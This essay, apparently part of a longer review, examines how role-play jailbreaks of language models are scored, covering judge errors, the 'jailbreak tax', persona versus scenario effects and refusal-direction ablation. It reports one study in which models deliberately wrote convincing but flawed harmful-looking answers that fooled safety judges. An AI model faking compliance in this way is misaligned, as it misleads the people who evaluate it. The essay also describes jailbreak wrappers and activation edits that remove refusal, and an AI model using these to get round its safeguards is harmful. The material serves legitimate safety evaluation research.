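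The result most relevant to characters comes from JailbreakChat, a role-play attack, tested on Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Its success rate fell from 90% to 63%, of which 58 points were partial successes and 5 were full ones. *JADES* is strict about full success and downgraded 41% of the answers that people had considered complete. If it made the same errors here, the real share of full answers would be about 8%, which is still low. The paper suggests that the role-play instructions may suppress direct, detailed content, or that the long prompt may use up so much of Vicuna's limited context window that the answer has to be short. Only the first explanation could have much to do with the character, and the experiment can't separate the two.

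The drop also varied by model. LAA fell from 90% to 49% on Llama 2 but only from 78% to 72% on GPT-4. If stronger models give fewer empty answers once jailbroken, nominal compliance probably inflates success rates less on today's frontier models than on the 2023 and 2024 models in these studies.

*GuidedBench* reports a bigger change. Researchers had claimed success rates above 90% for some attacks, but the best attack averaged about 29% on the new benchmark. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 29% is an average share of checklist points. It could mean that 29% of replies were complete or that every reply contained 29% of the required content. The *GuidedBench* team also rewrote most of the questions, partly to make sure that models refused them without a jailbreak. The best attack ran on only two of the five models, because it needs access to a model's internals.

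Stricter scoring can also raise a rate. *GuidedBench* found that the story filler in DeepInception replies had led older model-based judges to score those replies too low. This supports the earlier suggestion that some judges miss harmful content inside a narrative. But DeepInception still averaged only 8.7% across the five models, so there wasn't much content to miss. The benchmark graded only the first 512 tokens of each reply, so it would not have counted anything useful that came late in a long scene.

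*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares responses with reference answers. Its hand checks showed that GPT-4-based judges overstated success rates by 27% on average. All of these studies report that earlier rates were too high, but they define success differently. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneJailEval*, argue that no single standard can work, because truthfulness matters for instructions but hardly at all for hate speech. The same distinction applies to characters. A character's hostile voice may be the entire harmful answer when the request is for an insult, but it contributes nothing when the request is for a procedure.

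### Detailed answers that are false

A response can cover every required point and still be wrong. To measure this, *JADES* collected 200 responses from four jailbroken models to 50 new harmful questions with definite answers on Wikipedia. In 72% of the responses, nothing was correct. Some of these may have been refusals, but *JADES* used the attacks most likely to avoid them. Without a fact-checking step, the judge rated too many false answers as successes.

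Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, suspected that many reported jailbreaks are a "hallucination loop", in which a jailbroken model invents something that sounds dangerous and a judge model without the knowledge to check it accepts it. They pointed out that developers don't deliberately train models on reliable criminal know-how, and that what models pick up from the internet is often fragmentary, outdated or false. So a jailbroken model might only be imitating the way such material is written.

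The researchers tested four models' knowledge of drugs, weapons and financial fraud without jailbreaks, using questions based on manuals and underground forums. Answers to open questions contained only 17% to 28% of the expected keywords. On true-or-false questions, the models were right 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better relative to chance on multiple choice, with 41% to 62% correct. An answer counted only if the model picked it in all three shuffled versions of the question, which random guessing among four options would achieve less than 2% of the time.

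The models therefore had real but patchy knowledge. The open-question scores are hard to interpret because a model with only 7 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o. Any reluctance to answer would also lower keyword recall, so a model with a low score might still have the knowledge.

Yan and colleagues also tested judges by gradually replacing the facts in harmful answers with false ones while keeping the malicious tone. They concluded that judges tend to rely on toxic language. A model playing a seeded character can easily produce that language, whether or not it has any information about the subject.

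### Who is speaking in an empty answer?

In the bakery example, a user prompts the model to play Marta to get the forbidden gingerbread recipe. The model replies warmly, describes Marta's years at the oven and promises the recipe, but then says only to mix the right ingredients in the right amounts and bake until done.

Marta might be in control and happy to share the recipe, but if the model never learned it, she can only be vague or make something up. Yan and colleagues' results and the false answers in *JADES* make this plausible for specialised requests.

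Alternatively, the assistant might be evading the request in Marta's voice. If so, the model knows the recipe, but its training against giving it out still determines the content. The nearest evidence is in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), which describes well-aligned models that write the opposite of the harmful text a prompt asked for. The paper treats this as a kind of hallucination, distinct from failures caused by a lack of ability. *GuidedBench* describes replies in which the model says it can't help with the particular target and then offers general advice, which also looks like the assistant's work. But the evasion in these cases is fairly open, and none of these studies tested whether a model ever hides a refusal behind a character's enthusiasm.

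The last possibility is that the model misunderstood the prompt, which is probably the best-supported explanation for attacks that disguise or rewrite the request. *GuidedBench* found that when an attack translated requests into languages with little training data, the responses often strayed from the intent of the original request. Responses to another attack focused on reconstructing a disguised question instead of answering it. The villain's list of fragments looks like a similar case. *JailMeter* found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models lost track of complicated instructions and wrote something incoherent or irrelevant.

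Sometimes the model understands the prompt, but the attack has changed the request. An attack called PAIR rewrites requests to make them look innocent, and in one case from *JADES* the rewritten version asked about a different substance. The judge still compares the reply with the original request, so an accurate answer to the rewritten request can get a low score.

Two tests would help settle which explanation is right, since reading the empty reply more closely won't. The first keeps Marta and every other instruction the same but asks for something harmless that the model is free to give, such as a shortbread recipe. The second checks whether the model can produce the gingerbread recipe at all, for example by putting the plain request to a copy of the model without refusal training.

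| Explanation of Marta's empty gingerbread reply | Marta is asked for shortbread | The copy is asked plainly for gingerbread |
|---|---|---|
| Marta is in control, but the model doesn't know the recipe | Useful recipe | Nothing useful |
| The assistant is evading in Marta's voice | Useful recipe | Useful recipe |
| The model misunderstood the prompt | Off the point | Useful recipe |

The harmless question alone can't distinguish ignorance from evasion, because in both cases Marta would give a good shortbread recipe. It takes both tests.

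Some characters need a further test. Piet, the delivery driver who has never been in the kitchen, should also give a bad shortbread recipe. His reply would be coherent and on topic, but it would look like a misunderstanding in the table. If he gives the gingerbread recipe once the prompt says he has ten years' experience as a baker, his ignorance came from the character. A version of Marta who declines because of an old quarrel can be tested the same way, by removing the quarrel from the prompt.

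Fair matches are hard to find. Yan and colleagues turned 50 harmful tasks into harmless planning tasks with a similar structure, such as getting rid of pests instead of people. They noted that models are better at the harmless versions, partly because of what they were trained on. If Marta does well on shortbread and badly on gingerbread, the assistant may be holding back, or shortbread recipes may simply be more common in the training text. The harmless "twins" in *GuidedBench*, which change as few words of a question as possible, might be better matched. *GuidedBench* used them only to help write checklists, but someone could put the same questions inside a role-play wrapper. *JailMeter*'s judge passed all 100 answers to harmless instructions in one test, which shows that it accepts good answers. But those instructions had no jailbreak around them, so the test doesn't show whether a model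 can still give a good answer inside a role-play.

### How a better harm score can undercount control

Suppose a role-play wrapper produces 100 replies, of which 40 are useful, 40 are in character but empty, and 20 are ordinary refusals by the assistant. A judge that checks only for refusals would give a success rate of 80%, while a judge that checks for usefulness would give 40%. The 40% figure is a much better estimate of harm.

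Suppose the character controlled 30 of the useful replies. If it also controlled all 40 empty ones, because it was willing to help but didn't know the answer, then it controlled 70 replies out of 100. The usefulness score of 40% would understate its control by 30 points, and the cruder figure of 80% would happen to be closer. If the empty replies were all evasions or misunderstandings, the scores would be the same, but the character would have controlled only 30 replies and the usefulness score would be 10 points too high.

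The JailbreakChat success rate on Vicuna fell from 90% to 63% when many replies that wouldn't have helped an attacker were no longer counted. This drop also doesn't show that the character controlled fewer replies than the old figure suggested.

Researchers could keep more of this information without much extra work. The StrongREJECT judge already gives separate answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness before the formula combines them, but it marks empty replies as refusals, so reporting the three answers separately wouldn't be enough. Researchers would need to have the judge answer separately whether the reply declines the request and whether it contains anything useful. They could then use the harmless-question test on replies that don't decline but contain nothing useful.

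## Does a loss of capability show that the character is only partly in control?

Several studies have run something close to the harmless-question test, though on dozens of jailbreaks at once rather than one character at a time. They found that a jailbroken model often does worse on questions it can normally answer. A model loses accuracy when a prompt is hard to read, and it should lose accuracy when the character is someone who doesn't know much. The drop alone therefore doesn't show a partial takeover, in which the character gets the model to answer but the assistant still lowers the quality.

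### Willingness and ability

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish refusal from inability. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 forbidden prompts and gave the modified prompts to Dolphin, the model without safety behaviour. Dolphin answers such prompts even without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak that lowers its StrongREJECT score has probably made it less able to answer. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o, which has no reason to refuse exam questions.

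They also measured how often three safety-trained models failed to refuse under each jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that removed the most refusals tended to lead to the worst answers.

Part of this correlation may come from using phrase matching to count refusals. A jailbreak that turned a model's output into gibberish would seem very good at removing refusals, and the model would also do badly on an exam. The drops in quality are real, since both experiments measured them separately, but their link with willingness could be weaker than it looks.

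### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted questions that a model would refuse but whose answers could be checked. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, either with an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they created EvilMath, a set of school maths problems reworded to be about subjects like bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training would lead it to refuse. A twin set, UnicornMath, has the same problems reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version, so that strange wording alone wouldn't look like a loss of ability.

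The jailbreak tax is the fraction of normal accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{baseline accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

The baseline is the model's accuracy on plain questions before the researchers made it refuse them. Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions where the jailbreak succeeded, meaning that the model answered instead of refusing.

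For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Suppose someone tries a jailbreak on 1,000 of them, and the model refuses 600 and gets 300 of the other 400 right. Jailbroken accuracy is 300/400, or 75%, and the tax is (93.9 − 75) / 93.9, or about 20%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, accuracy would be 30% and the loss 68%, but most of that loss would come from the model's unwillingness to answer.

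The tax varied widely between the eight attacks. It was close to zero for a system-prompt instruction cancelling the ban, fine-tuning that undid the refusals, and many-shot prompts. These three attacks recovered nearly all of the model's normal accuracy, so learning to refuse hadn't destroyed the knowledge. The tax was highest for PAIR, which has one model rewrite prompts for another. Under PAIR, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on GSM8K, which leaves about 8% of answers correct. On EvilMath, PAIR and a similar attack called TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but the accuracy loss reached 26%.

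In one of their examples of such a loss, the task is to work out how much more one worker earns than another after 20 shipments, and the right answer is 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model gave detailed working but wrongly divided the shipments among several pay rates and got 7. The answer would look like full compliance to anyone who didn't check the arithmetic.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's tax and its success rate, which conflicts with Souly and colleagues' result. The two groups also disagree about PAIR, which Souly and colleagues considered one of the few effective attacks. Their results probably differ because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, whereas a maths answer is either right or wrong. Also, if PAIR's rewriting model changes one number, it ruins a maths problem, but such a change may hardly matter to an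 open-ended request. Nikolić and colleagues told the model not to change the question, but it may not always have followed this instruction.

PAIR is also the closest of the eight attacks to a seeded character, because its rewrites can include role-play and fictional scenarios. But they can also include emotional appeals, and the study doesn't report the tax for each kind of rewrite, so we can't tell how much, if any, of the 91% came from characters.

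### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested newer models and a larger set of attacks. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and ran them on five benchmarks made up mostly of biology questions. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, a second time at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before answering. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

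The table gives accuracy on plain questions, the average over all 28 jailbreaks, and the fraction lost, for the weakest and strongest set-ups.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
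| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% loss. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost an average of about 3.5%. Extra thinking seems to reduce the loss, since the published accuracies imply a mean loss of about 11% for Opus 4.6 without it.

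These losses differ slightly from the jailbreak tax because Zhu and colleagues scored every question, including any the model refused to answer. Refusals were probably rare because the questions were harmless, but a jailbreak can make even a harmless question look suspicious.

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. The rest included role-play, injected instructions and machine-generated strings. Ciphers caused the largest losses of capability, and their effect shrank gradually as models improved. The loss from the other attacks fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model, Sonnet 4, and Zhu and colleagues report that it stayed in single digits after that.

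The evidence that role-play barely reduces a strong model's capability is thin. The study's catalogue lists seven jailbreaks that use a persona, and five also use a cipher. Of the other two, one still reduced capability by 10% to 14% on some of the newer models. Both also contain injected instructions, so neither isolates the effect of the character.

Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken, whereas Nikolić and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 lost about as much with 405 billion parameters as with 8 or 70 billion. Both results could be right, because the attacks were different. A stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but no model can recover a detail that a rewriting attack has removed from the question. Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks used fixed templates, which always kept the question's content.

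### The work of reading the prompt

The simplest explanation for the loss is that a jailbreak gives the model extra work. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that decoding the prompt successfully correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and a model that can't decode a question will get it wrong whichever character is speaking.

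The models also seem to have trouble reasoning, not just reading. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in cipher, even if they can translate the cipher accurately. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, the loss was larger on benchmarks where reasoning before answering helps most. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. They think the extra work may compete with multi-step reasoning, but they didn't test this, and they treat the pattern as only suggestive because they used just five benchmarks.

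Losses also rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added. The rank correlation between added length and loss was 0.69 over all 28 attacks, and 0.72 among the nine that weren't ciphers. A role-play wrapper adds text too, so a page about Marta's childhood, her bakery and her opinions on recipes might lower accuracy somewhat just because of its length. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare that page with an equally long and equally irrelevant one that describes nobody.

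### A character who knows less

If the character is Piet, who has never been in the kitchen, the model's answers about baking should get worse as he gains more control. A loss of accuracy would then be a sign of successful role-play.

Some evidence suggests that personas change accuracy, but not in such an orderly way. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model it was an expert usually improved its performance or made no significant difference, but adding irrelevant details could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. The model may have treated those details as evidence about how capable the person was, or they may simply have interfered with the task. Either way, performance can drop sharply even when the prompt doesn't describe someone ignorant. The researchers' methods for stopping such details from affecting performance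 worked only on the largest, most capable models.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied how personas reduce performance on ordinary tasks. They took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and a task. They prepared each request with and without the role and added the same checkable rules to both versions, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase, then ran both on eight models.

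All eight models broke the rules more often when given the role, and the share of responses that followed every rule fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the rules, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and adjusting for response length made no real difference. Compliance fell mostly for rules about the content of the response, and less for rules about its outer structure.

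Other aspects of the work improved. With the role, a judge model rated the answers of seven of the eight models higher for expert depth, although the gain for Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The same seven models also scored higher for producing complete, usable work, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower. In one case, adding only the words "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis raised the score for expert depth from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. It is less clear whether the answers became more accurate, because that result reversed when the researchers used a different judge.

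A single accuracy figure would mix these changes together. On a test that requires a strict answer format, a persona might lower the score without reducing the model's knowledge. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by trying ten ways of asking, and in several they requested the final answer in a separate plain message.

These losses also occurred on ordinary requests, most of which gave the assistant no reason to resist. So if a model follows instructions less carefully under a jailbreak persona, that alone doesn't show that the assistant was resisting the persona. However, the roles in this study were mostly respectable professions, and playing a villain or an amateur might affect the model's performance differently.

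Ji and colleagues also scored how well the models played their roles. Scores for using the right tone and vocabulary ranged from 76 to 93 out of 100, while scores for reflecting the role's own perspective and judgement ranged from 47 to 80. Human raters often disagreed with the judge about tone, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap fits the earlier finding that a model can sound like a fictional character in interviews without the character determining many of the model's choices.

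### An assistant that holds back

The tax would be a measure of partial control if the assistant were agreeing to answer and then answering badly on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) shows that models can do this. The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and writing an answer that looks harmful but is deliberately flawed. Many models often chose the fake answer, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. More capable models weren't reliably more likely to choose it, but they wrote more convincing fakes when instructed to. The fakes fooled all eight judges in the study, including the StrongREJECT rubric running on GPT-5-mini.

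To check that the flaws were deliberate, the researchers instructed models to answer EvilMath's harmful-sounding problems dishonestly, then looked for wrong answers to problems the same model had solved in their unicorn versions. A calculation of the jailbreak tax would count these errors the same as errors caused by confusion.

The researchers could often detect deliberately wrong answers inside the network, however. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on examples of the same facts stated honestly and dishonestly. On the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, the probe distinguished deliberately wrong answers from correct ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96%. On two much smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it scored only 8% and 14%. Pushing QwQ-32B's activations along the probe's direction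 also raised the share of deliberately wrong answers to 96%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 5%.

This is good evidence that a model can hold back an answer it knows, but the researchers had offered the models that option, or told or trained them to do it. None of the experiments tested whether an assistant does it unprompted behind a seeded character. The probe's task was also easier than it would be with a real jailbreak, because it compared deliberate errors with correct answers. Explaining a jailbreak tax would require distinguishing deliberate errors from unintentional ones.

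Most of the losses in the other studies probably have a cause other than reluctance. Souly and colleagues saw drops in Dolphin, which has had its safety behaviour removed, and in GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, using 30 multi-step biology tasks that required tools. Its average loss over nine jailbreaks was 40%, although a model like that should have little reason to hold back. Some of these jailbreaks told the model to work in cipher throughout, which it only partly did, so the exact figure means little. Claude 3.5 Haiku's losses on EvilMath are harder to interpret, because those questions did look harmful. The attack may have confused the model, or the model may have been reluctant.

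Testing on harmless questions makes answers easy to mark, but it also removes the assistant's main reason to hold back. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the losses carry over to harmful requests. If assistants do sabotage some answers to harmful requests, a jailbreak could cause almost no loss of accuracy on the benchmark and still produce bad answers to those requests.

### Reading control from the tax

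Suppose the character controls a fraction $c$ of the answers and gets a fraction $a_C$ of those right, while the answers it doesn't control are right a fraction $a_A$ of the time. Overall accuracy is then

$$a = c\,a_C + (1-c)\,a_A.$$

Take a model that normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 72% right under a role-play wrapper, which is a tax of 20%. Each of these invented cases produces exactly that result:

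| What is happening | Answers the character controls | Accuracy when it is in control | Accuracy when it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is always in control and knows a bit less than the model | 100% | 72% | – |
| The character knows much less and is in control less than half the time | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| The character knows all that the model knows, but the assistant sabotages the remaining answers | 67% | 90% | 36% |
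| The character is never in control, and the long prompt causes mistakes | 0% | – | 72% |

A tax of 20% is therefore compatible with any amount of control. The tax goes up if Piet gains control in the second case, but down if the character gains control in the third. So a researcher who didn't already know what caused the loss couldn't tell whether a higher tax meant more control or less.

A jailbreak that causes no loss of capability is no easier to interpret. Nikolić and colleagues found almost no loss when they added a system-prompt instruction that cancelled the ban on the subject, and that attack needed no seeded character. Strong models also lose so little capability under most jailbreaks that there may soon be hardly any variation to explain.

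The pattern of errors could be more informative than the average score. Suppose Piet knows every road in the county but nothing about baking. If he is in control, the model should answer route questions as well as it normally does and fail baking questions that it could answer without the prompt. If the length of the prompt causes the errors, they should appear in both subjects, at least when the questions are equally hard. A researcher could then change the prompt so that Piet knows baking but not roads, altering as few words as possible, and see whether the errors move to route questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues include something similar among their criteria for a good persona prompt, which they call fidelity to the persona's attributes.

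The test needs harmless questions on both subjects, so that the assistant has no reason to sabotage either. The researcher could look for sabotage by giving the same forbidden question, in the same wrapper, to two copies of the model, one with refusal training and one without. If both copies answer but the one with refusal training does much worse, the assistant is probably sabotaging its answers. Nikolić and colleagues compared jailbroken answers with an unaligned model's answers to questions without a wrapper, so the jailbreak tax they measured doesn't separate the wrapper's effect from sabotage.

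## Is it the character that removes the refusal, or the rest of the prompt?

Even if careful human readers confirm that a role-play prompt got a full, correct answer to a forbidden request, the prompt's scenario or instructions, rather than its character, could have removed the refusal.

### What a success is worth as evidence

Write $C$ for control by the character and $S$ for a useful harmful answer, as before. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the character was in control, given that the attack succeeded:

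$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C) + P(S \mid \neg C)\,\bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr)}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has 100 replies and, before reading them, expects Marta the baker to be in control of 30 and 90% of those 30 to contain the recipe. That makes 27 expected successes with Marta in control. The other 70 replies can also contain the recipe, because of the scenario or the instructions.

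If these other routes work 5% of the time, they add 3.5 successes, and the probability that Marta was in control of a given success is 27/30.5, or 89%. If they work 60% of the time, they add 42 successes, and the probability is only 27/69, or 39%. If they work 90% of the time, the probability stays at 30%, so the success gives the researcher no evidence about whether Marta was in control.

Collecting more successes doesn't help, because in the 60% case about 39% of them would be Marta's however many there were. The researcher needs to know how often the other routes work.

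### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

There is good evidence that refusal can disappear without any character. It started with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a direction is one particular pattern of change in those numbers. The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. They scaled the difference to length 1, giving $\hat{r}$, and removed it from every activation $x$:

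$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

Refusal can be reduced or induced without a prompted character. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing one direction from the internal activations of 13 open chat models made them refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

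More recent work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different categories, although steering along them had similar effects on how much the model refused.

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent either the judgement that a request is harmful or the tendency to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by reading activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later, at the end of the chat formatting, they clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse.

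To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals had different effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the answer should be "No", which models also use to refuse. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

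Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks using machine-generated strings and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. So the model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that several kinds of jailbreak substantially reduced perceived harmfulness, but the size of the reduction didn't clearly match how often each kind succeeded.

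A high harmfulness signal with a low refusal signal doesn't rule out the character's influence, because a villain, like the assistant, can recognize a harmful request. The model might show this pattern if Marta knows that the bakery forbids sharing the recipe and shares it anyway. It might also show it if the instructions had weakened the assistant's refusal and Marta had nothing to do with it. A researcher has to change the prompt to tell these explanations apart.

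### Taking the wrapper apart

In the most detailed study of this kind, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They also wrote four wrappers, with academic, military, security-testing and historical settings.

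Each wrapper has three segments: a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. The researchers tested all eight combinations of keeping or removing each segment, without changing the request or the wording of the remaining segments. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else. The table gives averages for three of the models over four wrappers and 457 harmful requests, weighting each benchmark equally.

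| Segments around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona + scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona + closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario + closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
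| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The persona alone raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 percentage points. It added 31.2 points to a prompt that already had the scenario, 24.5 to one with the closing instructions, and 14.4 to one with both. Testing only the persona would have suggested that it hardly matters, while testing only the full wrapper might have made the persona seem responsible for the whole 80.2%.

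The persona's measured contribution depends on the order in which you add the segments. One fair way to divide the credit is to average each segment's contribution over all six possible orders (its Shapley value in game theory). By this measure, of the 66.3 points that the full wrapper adds to the plain request, the persona accounts for 15.3 (a little under a quarter), the scenario for 23.6 and the closing instructions for 27.4.

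The averages also limit how many of the full wrapper's successes needed the persona. The success rate was 80.2% with the persona and 65.8% without it, so the persona must have turned at least 14.4% of requests into successes. It can't have done so for more than the 34.2% that failed without it. These limits are 18% and 43% of the full wrapper's successes, so at least 57% of those successes would have happened without the persona.

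The rate without the persona is also a rough estimate of how often the other routes work. If we use that rate, 65.8%, in the Bayes example and keep the other invented numbers, a success raises the probability of control from 30% to only 37%. This assumes that the persona affects the outcome only when it is in control, but its text could still help or confuse the model when it isn't.

The persona's effect isn't consistent either. In a later experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tested two of the wrappers on all four models with 258 AdvBench requests. Their published baselines show that adding the persona to the other two segments raised harmful compliance by 10 to 14 points in three of the eight combinations of model and wrapper, and lowered it by up to 12 points in the other five. The average change was about zero, compared with +12.4 points for the same models across all four wrappers and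 both benchmarks in the earlier experiment. The narrower set of prompts or a change of judge could explain the difference. Both Qwen models also complied more than 92% of the time without the persona, so it had little room to raise their compliance.

These numbers could misstate the effect of a character in two ways. The persona segment also describes the assignment, so removing it removes both, which would make the character's effect look too large. A scenario can also imply a speaker without describing one, so some of the 65.8% could still come from a character that the scenario implies, which would make the effect look too small.

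The labels are uncertain as well. Humans did not audit a representative sample of them, and the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 that it counted as harmful compliance. If every uncertain or "other" label could be wrong, the persona's 12.4-point effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Under the same assumption, the scenario still adds at least 9.9 points to the closing instructions, and the closing instructions add at least 17.9 points to the scenario. The evidence that those two segments matter together is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the persona.

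### What the wrapper changes inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues also tracked the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the models. For plain requests, they subtracted the average activations on the harmless versions from the average on the harmful ones and called the result the reference, $r$. They did the same for wrapped requests to get $\delta$, and measured how much of the reference remained:

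$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one along the reference direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. They call the score *harmfulness retention* when they measure it over the tokens of the request, and *refusal transfer* over the formatting tokens that introduce the reply. These two sets of tokens are close to the two positions Zhao and colleagues used.

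When the wrapper removed a model's refusal of an AdvBench request, harmfulness retention in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80, but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. Refusal transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, when the model still refused despite the wrapper. In Llama, for example, the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 99% of its length at the request but only 29% at the start of the reply, where its direction also changed somewhat.

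This fits the idea that the model detects the harm but the signal doesn't produce a refusal, a pattern the paper calls *safety-relay attenuation*. But some of it follows from how the models work. They process text from left to right, so closing instructions can't change the activations over the request that precedes them.

The researchers then edited the activations at the start of the reply. For wrapped harmful requests, they added back the part of the difference that the wrapper had removed, which restored refusal to as much as 100% with the best settings. For plain harmful requests, they removed the reference direction, and the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests it had refused before. These tests were exploratory because the researchers chose the settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect. Adding the difference back also failed in some cases, such as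 Qwen3 with the military wrapper on AdvBench, where refusal rose by only 0.2 points.

So the activations at the start of the reply can control refusal, but restoring a refusal doesn't show what removed it. A more specific edit shifted the activations toward their average for prompts without one segment. The researchers chose the edit's settings on some requests and tested them on others. In prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, removing the scenario's effect lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and removing the closing instructions' effect lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points.

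Doing the same for the persona, in the full wrapper, lowered harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama and made almost no difference in the Qwen models. This is consistent with the effect of adding the persona, with the same wrappers and requests. Adding it had raised compliance by about 12 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama but lowered it in both Qwen models, so the Qwen models had no increase to undo.

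Even these edits don't cleanly isolate the effect of one segment. The scenario edit also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so part of its effect was to make the models refuse more in general.

### Can a persona signal switch refusal off?

The best evidence that the character can remove the refusal comes from Zhong and Li (2026), *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They found a direction for a "compliant" persona by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be compliant with its activations under opposite instructions. When they added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing it again at the same layer restored refusal to 96.8%, while removing a random direction two layers later left refusal at 1.6%.

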